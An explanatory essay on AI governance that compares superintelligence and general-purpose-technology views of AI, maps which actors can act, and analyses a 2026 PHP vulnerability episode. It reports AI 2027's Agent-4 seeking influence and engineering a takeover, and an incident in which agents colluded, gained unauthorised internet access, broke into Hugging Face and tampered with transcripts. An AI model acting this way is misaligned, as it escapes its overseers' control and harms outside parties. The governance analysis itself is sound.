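# AI governance strategy when it is unclear whether AI will be a superintelligence or a general-purpose technology

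## Two views of advanced AI and what each says about risk

AI governance is the study and practice of making decisions about artificial intelligence, and of the laws, institutions and agreements that would help people make them well. The officials, company staff, academics and philanthropic funders who work in it disagree about what AI will become. On the superintelligence view, AI will vastly exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work, perhaps quickly, so the outcome will depend on a few developers and moments. On the general-purpose-technology view, AI will change society through slow, widespread adoption, as electricity and computers did.

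In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe compared these two views and added a third, the ecology view, in which many different AI systems, services and organisations together exceed human abilities. He illustrated it with the work of two other writers. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines software copies of human minds, called emulations, that multiply and compete until most of them live at subsistence level. Biological humans lose their place in that economy without any single takeover event. The engineer Eric Drexler expects a large number of superhuman but narrow AI services, which he thinks people could build more safely than one integrated agent. The ecology view thus combines the highly capable machines of the superintelligence view with the many actors of the general-purpose-technology view.

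Dafoe gave weight to all three. He reasoned that the best division of effort depends on what kind of problem AI poses. Because he was very unsure which dynamics would prove critical, he argued for a broad portfolio of research and policy work. He acknowledged that this makes prioritizing harder, since researchers have to compare all the topics instead of dismissing most of them.

### From automated research to loss of control

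In the superintelligence view, rapid progress begins inside AI companies once their systems can do AI research. Each generation of AI then helps to build the next one faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The best-known recent account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. *AI 2027* uses a multiplier to track how much AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress, which comes from better training methods rather than more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

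| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help human researchers with code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do any coding task better than the best human coder, and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Carry out most research, with human direction | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform any human at AI research | 50 |

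Superintelligence, in the sense of AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December 2027.

AI 2027 assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up much less than coding labour grows. In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress only quadruples, because other bottlenecks remain and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so June's tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress by a factor of about five. Faster research also doesn't change the limits of what research can achieve. If human scientists would run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would run out in 18 to 37 days. The argument therefore depends on those limits being well above human ability, though not on growth continuing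 forever.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it rewards honesty only where a grader can check it. Agent-4, the system of September 2027, ends up with whatever dispositions scored best, including a drive to continue its research and gain influence, and these differ from the company's written rules. Researchers find warning signs but no proof. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve Agent-4's goals. The successor wins trust by giving officials and generals excellent advice, and a military build-up gives it factories and robots. Humans lose their last plausible chance of control around the end of 2027, and nearly all of them die in 2030. In the other ending, the committee slows down and humans stay in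 control, though *AI 2027* does not present that ending as a plan either.

The year 2027 was the *AI 2027* team's single most likely date at publication, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland in the scenario. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. Doubting the date or the vote does not by itself show a fault in the scenario's causal chain.

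*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert statements by the future they predict. Two of its groups expect rapid progress but disagree about who will control the result. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect developers to build superintelligence before they can align it, or make it act as its operators intend. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the operators to stay in control, so that the first to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to neutralise every rival easily. The lead would sustain itself because the leader's better AI would also do better research. A small group in charge of such a system could also overthrow its own government. A government that fears extinction has reason to worry about every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models), including its own,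 while a government that expects dominance worries mainly that a rival will build superintelligence first.

### From invention to reorganisation

Economists had a theory of slow technological revolutions by the early 1990s. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1995, identifies three features that distinguish the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor from ordinary inventions. A general-purpose technology is pervasive, with many industries using it as an input. It keeps improving, so its cost falls and more industries find it worth adopting. It also has "innovational complementarities", meaning that advances in the technology make research in the industries that use it more productive, and advances in those industries make it worth improving the technology further.

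Factory electrification shows why this last property brings both large gains and long delays. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to group the machines near the engine. Small electric motors let them arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. But an owner who merely swapped the engine for a motor gained little. The large gains came after firms redesigned whole buildings around production lines and learned to organise, hire and train differently. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which draws on the work of the economic historian Paul David. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the motors' share of installed horsepower at over 80 percent by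 1930.

In their model, the makers of the technology and its users each capture only part of the gain from their own improvements, and each side finds it hard to foresee what the other will do. As a result, ordinary market dealings produce innovation that comes "too little, too late". If the model is right, slow adoption is partly a failure that better institutions could correct.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied this history to AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also published in April 2025. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. Their chain has four stages. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes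 in organisations, norms and laws.

Each stage has its own limits on speed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety restricted how fast developers could collect experience on real roads. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make careful institutions slow to adopt AI. Many people can also use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Since benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, a jump in laboratory capability need not cause a sudden change in either. The two authors return to this point in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They do not predict that capabilities will stop improving, and they think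 a disappointing model release should not convert anyone to their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their account of control on a distinction between capability and power, where power means the ability to change one's environment. They accept that capabilities may rise indefinitely, but argue that humans would lose control only if capable systems also acquired power and used it against human interests. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can stop such systems from acquiring power, so they work on alignment to prevent its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power that systems acquire, using audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system may access, all of which engineers already use elsewhere. They expect market pressure to help, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying.

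### Where the two accounts collide

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team replies that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions, even though hospitals may take years to buy a prediction tool. The newsletter guide disputes what such numbers mean, citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 percent the year before.

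The disagreement over doctors deserves less attention than it gets, because the AI Futures Project's argument depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. If AI companies use their own systems to speed up research, an intelligence explosion can begin while most of the economy still runs on old software. Figures on average adoption can therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs and productivity without ruling out an intelligence explosion. Their essay also sets military AI aside as needing separate analysis. This is a serious gap, since military rivalry is a large part of why governments in *AI 2027* don't slow down.

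The dispute over speed limits is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI must learn much of what matters through real-world trials on people and organisations, which society will not allow anyone to rush. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in months, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently present systems learn from data, and better systems could learn from far less. This is a good reply about driving, but it is weaker about medicine or economic policy, where a trial lasts as long as the effects take to appear, however intelligent the person or machine analysing the results. *AI 2027* itself describes new drugs moving through the American regulator in 2028 at a speed that is unprecedented and "still excruciatingly slow". But the takeover in the scenario depends on persuasion, computing power and factories rather than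 drug approval, so defenders of the normal technology view have to show that the bottlenecks in those areas are equally hard to overcome.

Both sides expect the automation of AI research to be gradual, though the AI Futures Project adds that gradual progress can still be very fast. They disagree about what self-improvement would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks that lie outside the system. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

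### Misuse, accident and structural risk

The views also draw attention to different kinds of harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguished accidents, misuse and structure, and Dafoe connected this distinction to the three views in an essay the following year. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, for example when a criminal uses a language model to write fraudulent emails. An accident is an unintended harm that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented, such as a medical tool missing sick patients. In both cases, someone close to the harm could have averted it with better motives, more caution or more skill.

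Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and institutions, with no single person or group at fault. Dafoe's example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. Investigators looking for a negligent engineer or malicious driver would have missed all of these harms. The harms were diffuse and delayed, and existing institutions were poorly equipped to renegotiate who should bear them.

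Dafoe associates structural risk with the ecology view and especially the general-purpose-technology view, but it also appears in superintelligence scenarios such as *AI 2027*. Nobody on the committee in that scenario wants a hostile machine, yet some members vote to continue because a pause might hand the lead to China. Leaders in Beijing face the same pressure. Agent-4's flaw resembles an accident, but the decision to keep using it comes from the race, so an analyst who treats such a case only as a technical failure will miss part of the cause.

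The general-purpose-technology view also involves existential risk, the risk of extinction or of another destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Dafoe traces several routes to it from fairly mundane AI. The clearest is through nuclear deterrence, which rests on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Better undersea sensors and faster analysis of satellite images, neither of which requires a machine smarter than a person, could expose submarines and missile launchers, and a state that fears for its arsenal has more reason to fire early in a crisis. Second, if AI lowers the cost of surveillance and reduces the need for human labour, rulers depend less on the cooperation of the people they rule, and at the extreme a durable global totalitarianism becomes possible. Third, competition can push companies and states to give up whatever they value that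 does not help them win.

Some of these are risk factors, conditions that make a later catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Dafoe compares them to smoking, because a campaign against cigarettes can save more people from cancer than money spent on chemotherapy. A society that AI had made worse at deliberating, or more hostile to its neighbours, would be less prepared for any later superintelligence.

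Narayanan and Kapoor do not go this far. They expect inequality, job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power and democratic backsliding, and they judge these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative in the same way. People who hold the general-purpose-technology view therefore disagree about the size of the stakes with each other as well as with the other camp. Dafoe placed economists closest to that view, but some of them are worried too. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is Still Ours*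 (Görgen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". The statement is evidence that its signatories consider the issue urgent, but it gives little indication of which view they hold.

### How the views fit together in time

Dafoe said that his perspectives are compatible. He argued that even someone who worries mainly about superintelligence needs the general-purpose-technology view to foresee the political, economic and military conditions in which superintelligence would emerge.

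In November 2025, that year's two camps published a version of this idea without dates. Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement in Asterisk organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do in cognitive work, faster and more cheaply.

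They draw the line there for an economic reason. When a machine takes over one task, the people who did it usually move to another, and the tasks that aren't automated become the new bottleneck. If only part of AI research is automated, the rest limits the overall pace, so progress speeds up but doesn't explode. Strong AGI would break this pattern because it could also take over the new tasks and do them better than people. *AI 2027* includes some of this normality. In its scenario, the Pentagon wants OpenBrain's systems in late 2026, but procurement rules slow their integration.

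Both sides qualify this agreement. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of AI 2027 say in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if machines spend years at top human level in many jobs before they reach it in nearly all. Their median dates for strong AGI had by then moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could produce strong AGI at all, because they regard it as a joint property of a system and its environment that would take long interaction with the real world to build. If it developed gradually in this way, they think their framework might still apply.

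Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their newsletter that mixing the causal claims of the two theories may produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. The warning is fair against a forecaster who averages two dates. It has less force against someone who expects AI to spread like electricity for some years and leaves open whether research automation will then change that pattern. That person has one consistent, conditional account, and can disagree with either camp about how likely the change is and how much notice there would be.

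## Who can act, and where, under each view

Someone who expects a few companies to build superintelligence soon will try to influence different people from someone who expects AI to spread through offices and hospitals over decades. On the superintelligence view, Dafoe wrote, the priority is to help the few groups most likely to build superintelligence have good safety expertise, organisation and culture. On the ecology and general-purpose-technology views, the risk may be just as high, but it comes from many more scenarios, and the opportunities to reduce it are spread across them. Existing social institutions, and the social scientists and policymakers who understand them, therefore matter more.

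### Drawing up the list

It helps to start from decisions rather than organisations. In Dafoe's model of how research has an effect, somebody, perhaps a chief executive, a general or a diplomat, eventually makes an important choice, and earlier work helps if it gave that person better information, advisers or technical options. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, arranges the field's work on actors similarly, covering the key actors, the levers each one holds, and how others can influence their use of those levers.

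An analyst can map who is able to act by following AI from chips and data centres through training and release to applications, deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use, such as hospitals, banks or ministries) and the public. At each stage, the analyst can record who decides, what they can do in law and in practice, and who could persuade or compel them. The analyst can also estimate how much would change if they acted, which needs a separate answer under each view. If the outcome depends on who trains the next few models, an official who licenses chip exports has more influence over it than almost anyone. If it depends on whether hospitals check their diagnostic tools, the same official can affect little besides the price of computing.

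### From chips to release

A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States is the largest designer of chips for AI. Each of them can turn a customer away, and the governments that license their exports can force them to. People who hold the superintelligence view value this concentration because every frontier developer needs these chips in quantities that are hard to hide. Data centres are also hard to hide because they need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and their operators can stop a computation directly.

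Training is the most important link on this view. Frontier developers decide what to train, how much of their research to hand over to AI, and which safeguards to apply. They use new systems internally first, so much can happen before any outsider sees a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent list of what governments could do about this. Its 22 authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

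The first priority is visibility into how companies use AI internally for research. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies must report about it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standard reports, to governments and outside auditors, on how far AI has automated research, how fast progress is, who oversees the systems and what incidents have occurred. Governments could also require independent evaluators to test a system before the company uses it internally, or place auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of capability.

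The second priority is control over the pace and direction of research. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards or limit how quickly capabilities may rise. They could oversee data centres that run automated research and agree procedures with the operators for pausing particular workloads. They could require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection, so that a system cannot copy itself or its research elsewhere. Tax incentives, prizes and allocations of computing power could draw work towards safety research or neglected diseases. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government, the actor they rely on most, could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

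A company's employees should be counted separately from its management. They see evidence that outsiders don't, and they can refuse work, report misconduct or leave. Their influence does not always favour caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to restrain the company, used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, which made the decision unworkable, and he was back within days.

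National executives matter on this view because they can act within days, as the US government did when it intervened in model releases in 2026. Legislatures usually need months or years, and Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. They conclude that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, supply much of the expertise for this. The British and American institutes have skilled staff and early access to some models, but no licensing power. Their influence therefore depends on companies' cooperation and ministers' willingness to use their findings.

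The United States and China are especially important because either could undo the effect of the other's restraint. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents, fund research on verifying agreements, negotiate limits on destabilising development, and run war games. They also suggest that governments clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. These proposals add diplomats, intelligence agencies and defence ministries to the actors who matter. In *AI 2027*, fear of a Chinese rival sways the committee, and neither a company's safety team nor a domestic regulator could have removed that fear.

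### From release to everyday use

At release, a developer chooses whether to sell access to a model, restrict it to selected customers, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can reverse the first two choices by closing accounts or withdrawing the model, but it can't take back parameters that others have downloaded. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. One company's restraint may therefore delay wide access to a capability by only a few months, which could be decisive in a fast transition but nearly irrelevant in one that takes decades.

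Far more people make decisions about an AI system after its release than before, and on the general-purpose-technology view they include most of the important decision-makers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to rest mainly with people and organisations, and they think a growing share of ordinary work will consist of controlling AI. On this account, a hospital manager who decides what a diagnostic tool may do without a doctor's approval is doing AI governance.

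Sector regulators have the most direct legal power over such decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration already supervises medical devices, including those that use AI. Financial regulators responded to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, with new "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. Both needed staff who understood the technology in their sector, but not a theory of superintelligence. Standards bodies write the technical details that laws leave out, and a court may later use a published standard to judge whether a company was careful enough. Standards also ease the coordination problem between makers and users that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

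Courts and insurers influence deployers through money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, which showed other companies that they would be held responsible for their chatbots too. An insurer can act before any harm occurs by refusing cover or charging more for a badly supervised system. But courts need an injured party who can sue, and insurers need records of past losses to set a price. Neither works well for a catastrophe that happens once and leaves nobody able to pay, so people who hold the superintelligence view expect little from them.

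Employers decide whether to give workers time to learn a new tool and whether to redesign jobs around it. The large gains from electric motors came from this kind of redesign. Unions can bargain over how AI is used at work. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars film and television studios from requiring writers to use AI. Schools and universities determine how many people can use AI competently or notice its mistakes, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding treats this kind of broad skill as a foundation of national power. Local governments buy software for policing, benefits and schools, and some make their own rules. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission a bias audit before they use automated tools to screen job applicants.

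People who hold the superintelligence view also see a role for some of these actors. Much of Chan and colleagues' third priority, adaptation, depends on actors outside AI laboratories. They propose better medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological attacks, emergency plans for labour market disruption, and timely access to AI for citizens and civil society groups so that they can detect and contest unlawful uses. They also want governments to use AI safely in their own work, which makes ministries deployers. Many of these safeguards take years to establish, so even if the people responsible expected an intelligence explosion, they would have to start well before it.

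The table puts the two lists side by side.

| Link in the chain | Who decides | What they can do | Expected effect on the superintelligence view | Expected effect on the general-purpose-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, export officials | Refuse or license sales | Large, because few suppliers serve every developer | Small, because safe use depends on deployers |
| Data centres | Operators, utilities, local planners | Grant permits and power, monitor or pause work | Large, especially during automated research | Moderate, through cost and availability |
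| Training and internal use | Frontier developers, their staff, national executives | Set safeguards, admit auditors, slow down | Largest | Small, because most harm begins with deployment |
| Release | Developers, safety institutes | Test, restrict access, publish or withhold parameters | Large, but possibly too late | Moderate |
| Applications and shared software | Software companies, maintainers, standards bodies | Fix flaws, limit permissions, set technical rules | Mainly defence against misuse | Large |
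| Deployment | Employers, unions, sector regulators, insurers | Redesign work, bargain, inspect, refuse cover | Small outside governments, armed forces and AI companies | Largest |
| Public life | Courts, schools, local governments, voters | Award damages, teach, buy software, apply political pressure | Mostly indirect, through national executives | Large but slow |

### What the ecology view adds

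On the ecology view, some of the most important actors run the connections between AI systems. A 2026 incident described by Chan and colleagues shows why. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An evaluator testing a single agent in isolation could have missed the coordination. OpenAI's network engineers could have prevented it, and Hugging Face's security staff had to deal with the break-in, though they had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

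Under this view, the actors who matter also include cloud platforms, hosts of open-weight models, payment networks and the engineers who write the protocols that agents use to communicate. Competition authorities become more important too, because their decisions affect whether a few systems or many dominate a market. In an economy of software minds like the one Hanson describes, the institutions that define property and collect taxes could matter more than any single developer, because there would be no decisive training run for a developer to stop.

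### Opposite ends of a hierarchy

Narayanan and Kapoor describe control over AI as a hierarchy with governments at the top, end users at the bottom, and developers and deployers in between. The superintelligence view favours control at the top. If one uncontrolled system could harm everyone, each additional group with access adds another chance of failure, and only governments can bind every developer in a country. End users can contribute little under this view because they can't be expected to restrain a system more intelligent than its developers.

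The general-purpose-technology view favours action at the bottom, partly because the people there know what the AI is being used for. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or fraud victims. The company running the email service is more likely to notice that the same message went to a million strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor also count concentrated power among the serious risks of AI, so they see a plan that gives a few officials and companies control over AI as a new danger.

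Those who favour acting at the top must say who will restrain the people there. Dafoe calls this constitution design. It covers how the developer of a superintelligence should organise control over it and share the proceeds. Those who favour acting at the bottom must explain what happens when the most careless user can do great harm. Neither group relies on one end alone, since the rules that make a hospital careful often come from a national regulator.

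OpenAI's November 2025 statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, describes two schools of thought. In the first, AI behaves like earlier technologies, so conventional policy tools should work, and government should promote innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI, and work with companies against misuse. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can easily adapt. OpenAI would then keep most of those measures, but it doubts that typical regulation could do much. Developers would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries and with their safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

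OpenAI's division resembles the split between the two lists, but the company has a commercial interest in how governments draw it. It asks for minimal additional regulation of most developers, open-source models and almost all deployments of present technology, and it opposes a "50-state patchwork" of American rules. If AI becomes superintelligent, OpenAI would deal mainly with a few executive agencies. Legislatures, courts and state governments have little to do in either case. The argument that executive agencies can act faster may still be sound, since Chan and colleagues make a similar one. But they also want governments to consider compulsory reporting and outside evaluation, while OpenAI's statement relies more on shared standards among the companies. An account of who can act should include legislatures, courts and state governments, and what they could contribute.

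OpenAI wants an "AI resilience ecosystem" in both futures, modelled on the software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams that together make the internet safe enough to use. Less than a year after OpenAI proposed this, a cybersecurity emergency that involved AI from the start tested the internet's existing protections.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. In one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP could later treat as valid.

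Model developers helped find the flaws. Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that OpenAI funded an audit of PHP's source code by the security firm Calif, which found the memory flaw in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team later found both flaws independently, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. But Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

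If Calif is right, a criminal with similar expertise could have done the same work. Somebody may have tried: InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. Developers could still monitor accounts for attempts to build attacks, refuse some requests, or give defenders earlier access to better models. But withholding the next frontier model would not have removed the flaws, which had been in PHP for more than a decade, or taken existing models away from the people who had them.

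PHP's security team could have acted much earlier. A developer found the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The discovery followed an outside audit that the Foundation had funded with money from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body. The team designed several fixes, but each had a drawback. Some would have broken older programs, others could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others required changes to many extensions that the team did not control. Nobody knew of a working attack, few people understood that part of the code, and the team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation called "a structural failure". The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

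AI brought a working attack sooner. The problem had remained theoretical since 2024, but Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, twelve days after its audit began. AI also increased the maintainers' workload. Between July and late October they published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people doing this work as a small group of volunteers and contractors. A model developer can help here too. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which included PHP, security engineers check findings before they reach the maintainers. The companies whose websites run on PHP could pay for more maintainers, as the Foundation has asked them to do (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

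The next failures occurred between the maintainers and the websites. Rumours of the flaws spread online before the planned release. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, and copies circulated even after the firm deleted it, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, of publishing it early, which let attackers study it before most users had it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. A distributor that few AI governance maps would include was in a position to disrupt weeks of coordination.

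The European Union's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments took down hundreds of sites. Intermediaries such as WordPress and Laravel, whose PHP-based software is used by millions of site owners, urged customers to update or prepared patched versions for them. Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP. Greig also reported a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on old versions that the maintainers no longer fix. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. No developer or maintainer can make those owners upgrade, but an insurer could require it as a condition of cover, a government could require it in its contracts, and a hosting company could refuse to run the old versions.

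The results were better than many people had feared, at least at first. By late October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The relief was premature, because in November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The calm in October is weak evidence of overreaction, because a prompt response to a grave danger can also end quietly.

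Most of the missed opportunities in this case were with the people who maintained the software and ran the websites, so a funder using only the superintelligence list would have spoken to OpenAI and Google and overlooked the PHP security team. But a funder using only the general-purpose technology list might have wrongly assumed that a flaw without a known attack could wait a few more years, despite what model developers had released.

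### Common mapping errors

People listing the actors in AI governance can easily leave out those who matter only under the view they find less likely. The summary of key actors in *Advanced AI governance* includes AI companies, hardware suppliers, governments, standards organisations and the media, but doesn't name employers, unions, schools or insurers. This is understandable in a review of work on advanced AI, but anyone who reuses the list also adopts its emphasis. Conversely, Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside, so a list based on their essay would omit military leaders. One remedy is to ask a convinced supporter of each view to write a separate list, and to keep every actor who is important on either. Nobody needs to estimate how likely each view is until there is money to divide.

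Another error is to assume that an actor with formal authority can use it. OpenAI's board could legally dismiss its chief executive but lacked support among the staff. PHP's security team could have approved a fix in 2024, but it lacked people and a workable way of deciding. A map that notes such weaknesses also shows where modest help, such as two more engineers or a different voting rule, may achieve more than a new law.

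People who map these actors also tend to treat a country or company as one person. "The United States" includes export officials, state legislatures, courts and the armed forces, which often have different aims. The same actor can also belong on both lists. A local council that approves a data centre affects the supply of computing for frontier training, and it may also choose the software that determines who receives housing benefit. OpenAI trains frontier models, but in the PHP case its most useful contribution was paying for an audit of other people's software.

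Finally, a map of who can act will go out of date and miss some of the people who turn out to matter. Dafoe's example is the attempt to place nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly. Nobody could have predicted these men's roles in 1913, when H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs. Dafoe proposed building up a range of experts who can adapt their knowledge to whatever negotiation takes place, and whom the participants already trust.

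## Which policies help under both views and which conflict

The two camps disagree less about policy than about the future of AI, because many policies would be useful whichever view is right. Most of the serious disputes are about the smaller number that would help under one view and do harm under the other.

### A sorting procedure

An analyst can only sort policies that are specific. "Transparency" may mean that a company publishes a safety plan or that inspectors read its research logs, which have very different effects. For each policy, the analyst records what adopting it would change if the superintelligence view is right and what it would change if the general-purpose-technology view is right. The analyst also records the policy's downsides, including lost benefits and the political effort required, and whether it could be undone later.

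A no-regret policy is worth having whichever view proves right. Legal protection for whistleblowers is an example, since it could cover both an employee who reports a research system that has escaped supervision and one who reports a medical product whose maker has concealed its errors. Other policies help under one view and are harmless under the other. If a government rehearses how to pause automated research in a data centre and no intelligence explosion ever comes, it has lost only some staff time. A conflicting policy helps if one view is right and does harm if the other is. Publishing the parameters of the most capable models could give thousands of defenders and small companies a useful tool, or it could irreversibly release a system that nobody can control.

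Repealing a policy does not always undo its effects. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but the small companies that the law kept out of the market may never appear. By the time a government lifts an export ban on chips, the country it targeted may have built its own chip industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar test, robustness, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They ask policymakers to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also want governments to avoid restricting freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project doubts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own aims, such as preventing AI from entrenching discrimination, would pass that second test. This objection is fair, and it is a good reason to sort policies by their effects and costs first and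 argue about legitimacy separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also consider what a policy lets people learn about AI. This can favour either open or closed models, since open-weight models let independent researchers study AI risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use them.

### Four groups of resilience policies

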